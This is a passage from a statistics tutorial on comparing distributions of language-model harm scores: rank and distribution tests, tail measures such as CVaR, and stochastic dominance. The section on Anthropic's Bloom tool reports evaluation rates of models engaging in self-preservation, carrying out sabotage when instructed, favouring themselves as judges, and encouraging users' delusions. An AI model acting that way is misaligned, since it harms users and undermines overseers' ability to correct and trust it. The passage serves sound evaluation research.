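The largest gap, 0.08, is above the significance threshold, so the test detects a difference. That gap is at a score of 1 and reflects model A's mildly bad responses. Model B's severe responses cause a gap of 0.01, which is far too small to be significant by itself. The two curves also cross, because model B has more responses at the harmless end but model A has the larger share at or below each score from 2 to 9. Neither model is therefore better at every severity threshold, which $D$ alone does not show.

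$D$ depends only on the largest gap. The Cramér–von Mises test instead adds up the squared gaps at all scores. The Anderson–Darling test does this too, but divides each squared gap by $H(1-H)$, where $H$ is the pooled cumulative distribution. This gives more weight to gaps in the tails, where $H(1-H)$ is small. *Body and Tail* (2018) describes the two tests as the same squared distance with different weights, and notes that weighting only one end is better for studying a single tail. One-sided weighting suits harm scores, since evaluators rarely care whether two models differ in their most harmless responses.

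Linden (2026), in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests*, compared the three tests on simulated continuous data. The purpose was to check whether medical treatment groups have similar characteristics, but the statistics are the same. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 4,000 observations in two groups. Linden recorded how often each test detected a difference near the centre of the distribution, in the tails, or spread evenly across it.

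| Difference | Total observations | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Cramér–von Mises | Anderson–Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 1,000 | 45% | 15% | 19% |
| Tails | 4,000 | 14% | 7% | 91% |
| Spread evenly | 4,000 | 54% | 62% | 65% |

Of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests, only Anderson–Darling had much power against the tail difference. The pattern held for three groups in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (Linden, 2026). With 4,000 observations, Anderson–Darling detected the tail difference 62% of the time, while the other two tests detected it hardly more often than they gave false positives. But the tails in these simulations centred on the 5th and 95th percentiles, which are much less extreme than a behaviour that appears once in 100 responses.

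Heavily tied scores can also remove Anderson–Darling's advantage. For models A and B, the squared gaps are 0.0064 at a score of 1 and 0.0001 at a score of 2. In Linden's version of Cramér–von Mises, which counts each distinct score once and leaves out the top one, the severe responses contribute 0.0001 of the 0.0065 total, or 1.5%. Anderson–Darling divides each squared gap by $H(1-H)$, which raises their share to 13%. But it also multiplies each term by the number of responses tied at that score, which is 1,900 at a score of 1 and 90 at a score of 2, and this lowers their share to 0.7%. On a ten-point scale where nearly every response scores 1, the test cannot be relied on to find a difference in the tail.

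### Permutation tests

The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold assumes continuous scores without ties. A permutation test avoids that assumption. The evaluator calculates a statistic from the real data, pools the scores, and shuffles the labels that say which model produced each one. The evaluator then recalculates the statistic and repeats the shuffle many times. With $R$ shuffles, the p-value is

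$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one}}{R + 1}.$$

Each shuffle keeps the same scores, so it has the same ties as the real data. The smallest possible p-value with 9,999 shuffles is 0.0001.

Ties can make the p-value from the standard formula far too large. For the gap of 0.08 between models A and B, the formula gives a p-value of about 0.003. But only 100 of the 2,000 pooled responses scored above 1, and a random shuffle would have to assign at least 90 of those to one model to produce a gap that large. The chance of that is less than one in a quadrillion.

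In other cases the correction changes the result. If we compare model B with a model that scores 1 every time, the largest gap is 0.01, and the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not detect a difference. But random shuffles assign all ten severe responses to the same model only 0.2% of the time, so the permutation p-value is about 0.002. The Mann–Whitney test with its tie correction also detects the difference ($z$ = 3.2). Rank tests can thus detect a handful of severe responses when nearly all the other scores tie, but more varied ordinary scores would hide them.

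A permutation test works with any statistic, and the choice of statistic determines which differences it can detect. Models A and B have the same mean, so a test based on the difference in means gives a p-value of 1. A test based on the number of responses that score 8 or higher gives a p-value of about 0.002 and identifies model B as worse. The evaluator has to choose the statistic before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting only the lowest p-value raises the chance of a false positive.

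Shuffling individual responses is valid only if they are independent. If some responses are repeated answers to the same prompt, the evaluator has to keep each prompt's answers together and shuffle whole prompts. Because the shuffle assumes identical distributions, a small p-value for $\hat\theta$ may still reflect unequal spreads. Using the Brunner–Munzel statistic in the shuffle reduces this problem.

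### What 50 outputs per side can detect

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used both Mann–Whitney and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to find out whether language models can follow the rules of invented languages. In one experiment, they asked the models for stories in ordinary English, in English after a prompt that listed letter pairs rare in English, and in a new language built from those pairs. Each story's score was the share of its letter pairs that were on the list. They collected 50 stories per condition from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode.

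Fifty stories per condition were enough to detect the large effects. Every GPT-4o story in the new language used more rare pairs than any of its ordinary stories, so $U$ reached its maximum of 2,500 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap was 1. Neither test found a significant difference for Llama, a base model without instruction training. Its mean score was 0.091 when it was asked to write in the new language and 0.042 when the prompt only listed the pairs. Mann–Whitney gave $U$ = 1,414 ($\theta$ = 0.57, p = 0.23), and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap was 0.16 (permutation p = 0.41). The first mean is more than twice the second, but most of the scores were close to zero and a few were very high. From the standard deviations that Zimmerman and colleagues report, the difference of 0.049 has a standard error of about 0.030, so a test on the means would not have found it significant either.

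The ties at zero also affected the p-values. When Llama wrote in English, listing the rare pairs in the prompt produced a gap of 0.32 from its ordinary stories. The standard formula gave a p-value of 0.012, while the permutation test gave 0.002.

*Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable* (2019) measures effect size by $P(X<Y)$, which equals $\theta$ when there are no ties, and finds power by simulation because approximate formulas can mislead in small studies. As a rough approximation, with 50 responses per side and few ties, the Mann–Whitney estimate must be below about 0.39 or above 0.61 to be significant, and the true $\theta$ must be about 0.66 for 80% power. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of 0.28, or 14 of the 50 responses.

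With 50 responses per model, these tests mostly can't detect rare harms. If all other responses tie, six severe responses from one model and none from the other give a permutation p-value of 0.027, while five and none give 0.056. A result below 0.05 therefore requires severe harm in at least 12% of one model's responses when the other has none. A model that produces severe harm 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of producing none in 50 responses.

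In very large samples, by contrast, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) used permutation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to compare a million samples of human text with a million from language models, and warns that almost every result will be significant at this size. For two sets of a million continuous scores, a maximum gap of 0.002 between the cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. An evaluator with that much data learns more from the size and location of the gap than from the p-value.

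| Test | Most sensitive to | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney | One side tending to score higher | How much higher; differences in spread; rare severe scores among varied ordinary ones |
| Brunner–Munzel | The same, with valid p-values when spreads differ | The same |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | One large gap, usually near the middle | Small gaps in the tail |
| Cramér–von Mises | Moderate gaps across many scores | Small gaps in the tail |
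| Anderson–Darling | Gaps near either end | Tail gaps when most scores tie |
| Permutation test | Whatever its statistic measures | Whatever its statistic ignores |

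## How do density estimates and distances show where two distributions differ?

A small p-value is evidence that two distributions differ, but it doesn't show where they differ. For models A and B, the difference could be in the mild scores, the severe ones or both. Evaluators usually find out by plotting the scores, but the most common plots make a small tail nearly impossible to see.

### Histograms and density estimates

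A histogram divides the scale into bins and draws a bar for the share of responses in each. With continuous scores, wide bins can merge separate groups, and narrow bins produce a jagged outline that is mostly noise. A common rule sets the bin width at twice the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, divided by the cube root of the number of responses. For models A and B, both quantiles are 1, so the rule gives a width of zero.

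Kernel density estimation replaces the bins with a smooth curve. As Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, explains, the method puts a small bump at every score and adds the bumps up. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the estimated density at a point $x$ is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-s_i}{h}\right),$$

where the kernel $K$ sets the shape of a bump and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. The shape matters little, and most people use a bell curve (a Gaussian kernel). The bandwidth matters a lot. Halving it cuts the systematic error from smoothing to about a quarter but doubles the random variance. Standard rules look for the bandwidth with the smallest squared error over the whole curve, so a tail with 1% of the responses has little influence on the choice.

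With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, model B's curve has a main peak about 0.4 high (0.99 × 0.399) at a score of 1. Its ten severe responses form a bump about 0.004 high (0.01 × 0.399) at a score of 10. If the main peak is 10 centimetres tall on the page, the bump is one millimetre tall. A smaller bandwidth doesn't make the bump easier to see, because it makes the peak and the bump taller in the same proportion. Model A's scores of 2 merge into its main peak, which is 0.39 high, so the two models' curves look almost the same.

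The curves are also wrong at the lower end. Nearly half the area under each one lies below 1, where no score can fall. Toxicity classifier scores, which range from 0 to 1, cause the same problem because most of them are usually close to 0. *A Fast, Closed-Form Bandwidth Selector for the Beta Kernel Density Estimator* (2026) recommends a beta kernel for such data. The kernel's bumps never extend past 0 or 1 and become narrower near the ends, but before this paper it lacked a simple formula for the bandwidth. Smoothing whole-number scores can be reasonable when they take many values, as Chen does with memory-test scores from 4,044 people. A bar chart is better for a ten-point scale where nearly every response scores 1.

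### Plots that show the tail

A survival curve shows, for each score, the share of responses at or above it. Model A's curve is at 100% for a score of 1, 9% for a score of 2 and zero after that. Model B's drops to 1% at a score of 2 and stays there up to a score of 10. On a logarithmic axis, where equal steps mean equal ratios, 1% is a third of the way up if the axis runs from 0.1% to 100%, so model B's severe responses appear as a long horizontal line that model A doesn't have. That line is based on only ten responses, so the plot also needs an uncertainty band.

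A shift function compares the two distributions quantile by quantile. For each share $q$, it plots the difference $Q_B(q) - Q_A(q)$, where $Q_A(q)$ and $Q_B(q)$ are the quantiles of models A and B at $q$.

| Quantiles | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 91% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 91%, up to 99% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Above 99% | 2 | 10 | +8 |

A shift function shows the direction and size of differences in both level and spread. In general, a flat line means that one condition's scores are higher by the same amount throughout, and an upward slope means that its scores are more spread out. *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan* uses shift functions this way to compare the spread of men's and women's brain measurements.

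The result depends on which quantiles the evaluator plots. Wilcox and Rousselet (2023) study two methods in *A Quantile Shift Approach To Main Effects And Interactions*, one of which compares the deciles (the 10%, 20%, ..., 90% quantiles). Every decile of both models is 1, so comparing the deciles directly shows no difference. Wilcox and Rousselet use the Harrell–Davis estimator, which averages over neighbouring scores in the ordered list. It would put model B about 0.15 points lower at the 90% quantile, making B look slightly better. An evaluator worried about rare harms has to include quantiles such as 99.5%, even though they depend on few responses.

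Density plots are poor at detecting even simple differences between distributions. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) turned several kinds of plot into formal tests and ran them on simulated bell curves, one shifted by 0.3 standard deviations. A test based on quantiles had the most power overall, and the one based on densities had the least.

### What different distances count as far apart

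A distance reduces the comparison between two distributions to one number, which can be used to rank many comparisons or as the statistic in a permutation test. Different distances use different definitions of how far apart two distributions are.

Total variation is half the sum of the differences between the two models' shares at each score:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_s |p_A(s)-p_B(s)| = \tfrac12(0.08+0.09+0.01) = 0.09.$$

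Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of scores. Here that set is the single score 2, which 9% of model A's responses get and none of model B's do. The measure ignores how far apart the scores are, so a 10 in place of a 1 counts no more than a 2 in place of a 1.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of responses moved times the number of points they move. To turn model A's distribution into model B's, we move 8% of responses from 2 down to 1 and 1% from 2 up to 10. The work is 0.08 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.16, half from the mild scores and half from the tail. It also equals the average absolute height of the shift function. If we keep the signs, the two halves cancel to zero, which is the difference in means.

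The Wasserstein distance therefore detects a difference that the mean misses, but it doesn't show which model is worse. Swapping the models gives 0.16 again, as does comparing a harmless model with one that scores 2 in 16% of its responses and 1 in the rest.

Energy distance compares typical differences between the conditions with typical differences within each of them. If $A$ and $A'$ are two random scores from model A, and $B$ and $B'$ two from model B, it is

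$$2\operatorname{E}|A-B| - \operatorname{E}|A-A'| - \operatorname{E}|B-B'|,$$

which comes to 0.3564 − 0.1638 − 0.1782 = 0.0144. For single-number scores this equals twice the sum of the squared gaps between the cumulative distributions, with each gap multiplied by its width. Squaring shrinks small gaps the most, so only 11% of the total comes from the tail.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two conditions' means that any function in a chosen class can produce, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) defines it. A kernel $k(x,y)$, which here measures how similar two responses are, determines the class, and

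$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{E}k(A,A') + \operatorname{E}k(B,B') - 2\operatorname{E}k(A,B).$$

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) estimates the squared MMD by averaging the kernel over pairs of responses, leaving out each response's similarity to itself. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared MMD between models A and B is 0.0059. That kernel treats a 6 and a 10 as almost equally unlike a 1, because both are many widths away. With the kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, the MMD is the difference in means, which is zero for these two models. Statisticians call a kernel "characteristic" if its MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

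Suppose that model B's ten worst responses had scored 3 instead of 10:

| Distance | Models A and B | With 3s instead of 10s | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.09 | Many responses with different scores |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Many responses that differ, or a few that differ by a lot |
| Energy distance | 0.0144 | 0.0130 | The same, but with less weight on small groups |
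| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.0059 | 0.0050 | Many responses that the kernel treats as unlike |

The Wasserstein distance is the most sensitive of these measures to severity. It also treats every step on the severity scale as equal, which may not be true of real scales.

Values from different distance measures are not directly comparable. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models' answers to a security survey with experts' answers, using one agreement score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence and another based on the chi-square statistic. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from an equal mixture of the two and, like total variation, ignores the spacing between answer values. The models consistently get higher agreement scores with the Jensen–Shannon version, but the two scores use different scales,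 so this is not evidence of a closer match.

### Comparing text without a harm score

Evaluators may need to compare the text itself when nobody has scored the responses, or when they want to catch changes that no existing score covers. Raw text is hard to compare directly because, as Park, Choi and Jeon (2025) note in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, it has no standard numerical form. Two samples of long responses from the same model may have no response in common, in which case the total variation between them would be 1, its maximum.

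Texts are usually compared using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, paraphrase hotel reviews and then paraphrase its own paraphrases. If its writing resembled human writing, the difference between a review and its paraphrase should match the difference between the first and second paraphrases. They compared how the embeddings clustered and found that GPT-3.5's text remained distinct from the human text.

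Once each response is a list of numbers, an evaluator can compute an MMD from the similarities between lists. The evaluator can also use a nearest-neighbour test such as *ASK-NN* (2026), which tests for changes in text over time. These tests pool the responses and check whether each response's closest neighbours tend to come from its own condition.

A third option is to train a classifier to predict which condition produced a response and test it on responses it hasn't seen. If its accuracy is clearly above 50%, the conditions differ. But accuracy is a poor statistic for rare harms. If the only difference between two models is that one gives a harmful response 1% of the time, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time, and an evaluator would need roughly 78,000 test responses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Evaluators can learn more by reading the responses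 that the classifier most confidently assigns to one model.

All these methods can detect only differences that remain after the responses are converted to numbers. An embedding that mostly captures topic may place a refusal close to a harmful answer on the same subject. *AgentProv* (2026), which applies MMD to commercial model services, treats two responses as the same if they come from the same prompt template and choose the same kind of option. It therefore ignores changes in wording that don't affect the choice. This is useful when only the choice matters, but it means the method would miss other changes in behaviour, such as the model starting to insult its users.

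### Testing changed prompts and models

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, built a general test that uses embeddings. An evaluator samples the same number of responses to an original prompt and to a changed one. The test measures the similarity of every pair of responses to the original prompt, and of every pair with one response from each prompt. It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities and gets a p-value by shuffling the responses between the prompts. The same procedure works if the prompt stays fixed and the model changes.

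In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected the responses to change for four non-medical roles, such as a comedian and a child, but not for four medical ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly fitted this pattern. No medical role had a significant effect on either model, but two of the other roles did on GPT-4 and three did on GPT-3.5. Smaller models were less predictable. Gemma-2-9B's responses changed significantly for three of the medical roles and for none of the others.

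But these verdicts depend heavily on the embedding and the distance. Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with alternatives to their default choices:

| Choice varied | Medical roles with a significant effect (of 4) | Other roles with a significant effect (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding: ada-002 (default) | 0 | 3 |
| Embedding: Jasper, Stella or Kalm | 4 | 4 |
| Distance: Jensen–Shannon (default) | 0 | 2 |
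| Distance: Wasserstein | 0 | 3 |
| Distance: energy | 4 | 4 |

Rauba and colleagues stress that the order of the roles stays much the same across embeddings, and the child and the comedian do usually have the largest effects. With the Jasper embedding, for example, the doctor's effect was 0.07 and the child's 0.48. An effect's size relative to others on the same scale is therefore more informative here than whether it passed the significance threshold. An auditor who reported only that playing a doctor "does not change" GPT-3.5's responses would be giving a result that depends as much on the ada-002 embedding as on the model.

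The method also has little power to detect rare changes. If one response in 100 to the new prompt is harmful and the rest are unaffected, only 1% of the similarities between responses to the two prompts change.

### Reading the responses

Evaluators can also read the responses themselves, and how software displays them affects what people notice. After their interviews, Reif and colleagues ran three experiments on GROVE, a tool that merges many responses into one graph. Each word or phrase that several responses share becomes a single node, and each response is a path through the graph. Crowdworkers played the part of game designers and used both the graph and a plain list.

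People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph than with the list when judging which of two sets of responses was more diverse. The list was better for details. With it, people were about 6 points more accurate when answering questions about one set of 20 responses, such as which name appeared most often, and 10 points more accurate when looking for specific differences between two prompts, with 20 responses from each.

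Looking for a rare harmful response is more like the detailed tasks, so the list is probably the safer choice. GROVE has a slider that fades words found in few responses, which makes common patterns clearer but could hide the rare responses a safety evaluator is looking for.

### Do simulated people vary as much as real ones?

Researchers also use these distances to compare models with human populations. Many now ask language models to answer surveys as different people, and a model can get the average answer right while giving these people answers that are too similar.

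In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 12 tasks, including predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to personality surveys. On nine of the tasks, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's. Even two samples of people differ by chance, so they resampled the human data to estimate the smallest distance a model could reasonably achieve. The best model's distance on each task averaged 4.6 times that minimum.

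Part of the problem was that the models' responses varied too little. Huang and colleagues examined the spread of responses from seven leading models and found that the six general-purpose ones reproduced between 53% and 70% of the human standard deviation. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages but had the narrowest spread. Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93% of the human standard deviation. It ranked second of the 20 models at matching distributions but only 18th at predicting individuals.

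*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the experiment, 52 people in their twenties said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of 12 promotions. The paper compared the models with a crude baseline that ignores the promotion and always predicts the pooled human distribution. The baseline's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.64 packs, compared with 1.47 packs for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This baseline is unusually hard to beat because the promotions had little effect on people's answers. Several models did beat it on a different question, which brand people would choose.

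The ranking of the models depended on the measure. Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in the average number of packs, 0.73, but its Wasserstein distance was 1.81. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger error in the average, 1.43, but its Wasserstein distance was only slightly higher than that, at 1.47. A Wasserstein-1 distance is at least the difference in means, and it is larger only when some quantiles are too high and others too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors under a given promotion were therefore mostly in one direction, while Qwen3-VL-8B's largely cancelled out in the average, as the differences between models A and B do.

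Models' answers commonly vary less than human answers, but not always. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared models' predictions with human answers in four datasets. The median ratio of the models' standard deviation to the human one was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three of them, but 0.99 in a survey about the 2016 US election. Why the spread shrinks is unclear. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes training on human feedback as a plausible cause, since it makes models' responses less varied in general, but does not treat the link as established. According to earlier research cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models describe a group's distribution of answers better than they simulate it, so they may have learned more about human variety than their simulated answers show.

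A model can match the spread of human answers and still get individual answers wrong. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues studied, further training on human answers raised a model's spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the model became worse at predicting how a particular person's answer to a particular question would differ from the average. Shuffling a model's predictions among the people would not change any distance between the pooled distributions, so these distances don't measure how well the model predicts individuals.

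## Which measures describe the worst outcomes?

Distances such as the Wasserstein distance weight differences at the harmless end of the scale as heavily as differences at the harmful end. An evaluator concerned mainly with severe responses can measure the harmful end directly, usually with an exceedance rate, a high quantile, a conditional value at risk (CVaR) or the maximum score. Which of two models looks worse can depend on which of these measures the evaluator uses.

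### Four measures of the tail

The exceedance rate is the share of responses whose score reaches a chosen threshold $t$, or $P(S \ge t)$. At a threshold of 2, it is 9% for model A and 1% for model B. At any threshold from 3 to 10, it is 0% for model A and still 1% for model B. The rate is easy to explain, but it does not measure how far a score exceeds the threshold, so with a threshold of 3, a score of 3 counts as much as a score of 10.

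The rate also depends on which prompts the model receives. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define it for each combination of model, severity measure and explicit prompt distribution. They estimated how often artificially generated prompts make models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, and the estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. They also note that as the threshold rises, fewer responses reach it, so direct sampling eventually provides too little data.

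A high quantile, called the value at risk in finance, is the score that a chosen share of responses, such as 99%, do not exceed. It does not measure how far the remaining responses exceed that score. Model B's 99% quantile is 1, and it would be 1 whether the remaining ten responses scored 2 or 10.

CVaR is the average score within a chosen worst share $w$ of the responses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_w = \frac{1}{w}\int_{1-w}^{1} Q(u)\,du,$$

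where $Q(u)$ is the quantile at share $u$. With a sample, we sort the scores, take the worst share and average it.

| Worst share | Responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Model A's worst tenth consists of 90 twos and ten ones, and model B's of ten tens and 90 ones. Both add up to 190, so the models look equal when compared on their worst tenth, but model B looks far worse when they are compared on their worst hundredth. The models tie at every share of 9% or more, because such a share contains all the harmful responses of both. The evaluator should therefore choose the share before seeing the results. A very small share is less reliable because it contains few responses. Another 1,000 responses from model B could easily include only seven tens, and its worst hundredth would then average 7.3.

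Ties can cause a more basic error. Many papers define CVaR as the average of all scores at or above the quantile, $\operatorname{E}[S \mid S \ge Q(1-w)]$. For continuous scores, this equals the average of the worst fraction $w$. But model B's 99% quantile is 1, and all its responses score at least 1, so the formula gives its overall mean of 1.09, compared with 2 for model A. An evaluator who applied the formula to the worst hundredth would wrongly conclude that model A was more dangerous.

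The maximum depends on a single response, and it tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare severe response. For model B, the expected maximum is 1.9 with ten responses, 6.7 with 100 and about 10 with 1,000. Comparing maxima from samples of different sizes is therefore misleading. If two models have identical distributions of continuous scores, and an evaluator takes 1,000 responses from one and 100 from the other, the larger sample will contain the highest score 91% of the time (1,000/1,100). The maximum is still useful for showing that a model can produce a catastrophic response, since one confirmed example is enough to prove it.

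### How much CVaR adds to the mean

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using CVaR as the main measure. Three language models judged each response for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. The paper combined these ratings into a harm score $H$ between 0 and 1, then converted it to roughly $-\log(1-H)$, which spreads out scores close to 1.

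The conversion matters because CVaR depends on the spacing of the scale. On the original scale from 0 to 1, ten of the 11 models had a CVaR between 0.96 and 1.00 for the worst 5% of prompts, so they looked nearly the same. On the logarithmic scale, the same ten ranged from 3.5 to 8.4. An exceedance rate doesn't depend on the spacing, because a response that is above a threshold on one scale is above the matching threshold on the other.

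The results of Abhishek and colleagues don't support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails. Wherever one model's CVaR is more than twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. Ranking the models by CVaR instead of the mean only swaps two neighbours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the paper's table, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although the paper also presents them as a pair whose order changes.

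The tail estimates are also less precise than the means, because the worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model with the highest risk, the mean was 2.15 with a 95% interval from 2.00 to 2.31, while the CVaR was 8.40 with an interval from 6.89 to 10.17. Even so, 44 of the 55 pairs of models had clearly different CVaRs.

### Bloom's two metrics

Anthropic's Bloom tool, released in December 2025, can report both an exceedance rate and an average. Its "elicitation rate" is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and its "average presence score" is the mean score.

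The average score and the elicitation rate can rank two models in opposite orders. If one model scores 6 in every run, its average is 6 and its elicitation rate is zero. If another scores 7 in a tenth of its runs and 1 in the rest, its average is 1.6 and its elicitation rate is 10%. The average is better for judging how strongly a trait affects a model's behaviour in general, and the elicitation rate for judging how often the behaviour is clearly present. Models A and B have equal averages, but their elicitation rates are 0% and 1%.

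Gupta and colleagues had a practical reason to use a threshold. They compared the judge's scores with their own on 40 transcripts, and the two agreed best at the low and high ends of the scale. Disagreements about whether to score a run 4 or 5 change the average but not the elicitation rate. However, moving a run from 6 to 7 crosses the threshold and changes the rate as much as moving it from 1 to 10.

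Anthropic used the elicitation rate to compare 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.00 for encouraging users' delusions and for carrying out sabotage when instructed, 0.10 for self-preservation, and 0.43 for favouring itself when it was supposed to be a neutral judge. DeepSeek V3's rates were between 0.70 and 0.91. A rate of 0.00 over 300 runs does not rule out rare severe behaviour, since a model with a 1% rate, like model B, would produce no severe runs about 5% of the time.

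Both metrics also depend on the model that plays the user. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a version instructed to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The two versions' average scores differed by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user and by about six when other models did.

### Stochastic dominance

The verdict can depend on the cutoff, but an evaluator can sometimes avoid choosing one. If model X's exceedance rate is no higher than model Y's at any threshold, and is lower at one or more, X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y. X's expected harm is then no greater than Y's, however much harm is assigned to each score, as long as higher scores count as worse. Neither model A nor model B dominates the other, because A has the higher exceedance rate at a threshold of 2 and B has the higher rate at every threshold above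 that.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition than first-order dominance. For model X to dominate model Y, its CVaR must be no higher than Y's for every share of worst outcomes, including 100%, where CVaR is the mean. Model A dominates model B in this sense because their CVaRs are equal at shares of 9% or more and A's is lower at all smaller shares.

X dominates Y to second order exactly when every risk-averse person, meaning anyone who thinks each additional point does at least as much harm as the one before, expects no more harm from X than from Y. For example, if harm grows with the square of the distance from 1, model B does nine times as much harm as model A. People who don't share this view of harm may rank the models differently. If every response above 1 leads to one complaint, however bad it is, model A causes 90 complaints and model B causes ten.

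When higher scores are worse, adding the standard deviation to the mean to penalise risk can make a better model look worse. A model that scores 2 every time has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of zero, for a total of 2. A model that scores 2 in 80% of its responses and 1 in the rest is never worse, but its mean of 1.8 and standard deviation of 0.4 total 2.2.

With real samples, the curves often cross slightly, so exact dominance is rare. Statisticians therefore measure how badly the data violate it. For first-order dominance of model A over model B, the violation ratio is

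$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_0^1 \left(Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)\right)_+^2 du}{\int_0^1 \left(Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)\right)^2 du} = \frac{0.08}{0.08+0.64} \approx 0.11,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The 0.08 comes from the 8% of quantiles at which model A is one point worse, and the 0.64 from the 1% at which model B is eight points worse. A ratio of 0 means that model A dominates, and a ratio of 1 that model B does. Squaring gives the severe responses most of the weight, so model A comes close to first-order dominance.

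### Ranking language models by their tails

Researchers in language processing had used first-order dominance to compare models before *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests of second-order dominance for the same purpose. Higher scores are better in that paper, so the worst outcomes are in the low tail, and the definitions above use the opposite signs from the paper's.

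Their tests compare every pair of models. They average each model's violation ratios against all the others, and a lower average means a better model. They estimate the random error with 1,000 bootstrap samples (drawn with replacement from the original scores), correct for the number of comparisons, and combine the pairwise results into one ranking.

One of Nitsure and colleagues' two datasets, Mix-Instruct, tests how well models follow instructions. It has 5,000 test instructions, with responses from 12 models and eight automatic scores for how well each response matches an expected one. They converted each score to its rank among all models' responses, then combined the eight ranks with a geometric mean to give each response a single number. They then ranked the models in several ways. The usual method on leaderboards is the mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats others but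 not by how much.

| Ranking method | Flan-T5's place among 12 models |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 6th |
| First-order dominance | 11th |
| Second-order dominance | 12th |
| Second-order dominance, using ChatGPT's judgments | 11th |

Flan-T5, a model from Google, ranks in the middle by win rate but last by second-order dominance, because its bad responses were so bad. It also ranks near the bottom in ChatGPT's separate judgments of the same responses. This is good evidence that win rates can hide very bad responses, but weaker evidence against averages. A plain average reflects how bad each failure is, and the published results don't include a ranking by average.

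The other dataset is closer to a safety evaluation. Five open models each wrote ten continuations for each of about 20,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text fragments, and the Perspective API, a classifier, scored them on six kinds of toxicity. On the full set, first- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking, with MPT-30B best and Llama 2 70B worst. The ranking depended more on which text was given to the classifier. On the toxic openings alone, Llama 2 70B came fourth of five when the classifier scored only the continuation, and first when it scored the opening as well.

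Combining several scores into one number can hide how they vary together. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), extends first-order dominance tests to several scores at once.

### The shape of the tail

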